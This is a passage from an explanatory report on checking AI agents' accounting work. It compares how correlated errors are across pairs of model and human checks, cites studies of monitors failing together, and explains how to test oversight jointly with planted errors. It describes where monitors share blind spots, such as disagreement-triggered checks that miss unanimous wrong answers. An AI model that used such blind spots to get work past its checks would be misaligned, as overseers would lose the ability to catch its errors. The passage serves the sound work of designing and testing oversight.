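Two checks tend to miss the same error if they rely on the same information or the same way of reading it. No study has compared the following pairs in an office, so the last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Pair of checks | What they share | Risk of missing the same error |
|---|---|---|
| One model, run twice | Its training and the documents | Very high |
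| Models from two companies | Much of their training text and the documents | High |
| A model and a person who sees its answer first | The model's answer | High |
| A model and a person who redoes the work unseen | The documents and any ambiguity in them | Moderate |
| A model that read the invoice and a match with the bank statement | Almost nothing, for the amount paid | Low for amounts, high for the choice of account |

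The last pair is the best for checking an amount because the bank's record comes from a different source, but even this pair can catch only the kinds of error that the check tests for.

People's errors are less correlated than models' errors. In Kohli's tests, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes and the human annotators 4.0 to 5.8. Reviewers must also catch enough errors to be useful. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the correlation between the gate's misses and the testers' misses works out to only about 0.09, but the testers caught too few dangerous commands to add much.

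Some systems use an independent check only when the models disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes one that calls a logic-checking program when five models split three to two. This saves computing time, but it never tests the cases in which all five agree on a wrong answer. In accounting, where comparing two amounts takes very little computation, an independent check should run on every case.

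A firm also has to test its checks together. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the programs failed independently would estimate about three joint failures in 100 million hours, when the true number is about 1,000.

The joint test needs far fewer cases if the firm plants errors. Suppose a separate sample has shown that 2% of an agent's reconciliations contain an error. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 escape, the firm must show that its checks jointly miss fewer than 0.5% of errors. By the rule of three, 600 planted errors with no joint miss would be enough, compared with 30,000 ordinary cases. The gate and reviewer in the example would fail this test even if they were independent, because 12 of the 600 errors would be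 expected to get past both.

Planted errors may be easier to find than the agent's real ones, so the firm still has to redo a random sample of released work from the source documents.
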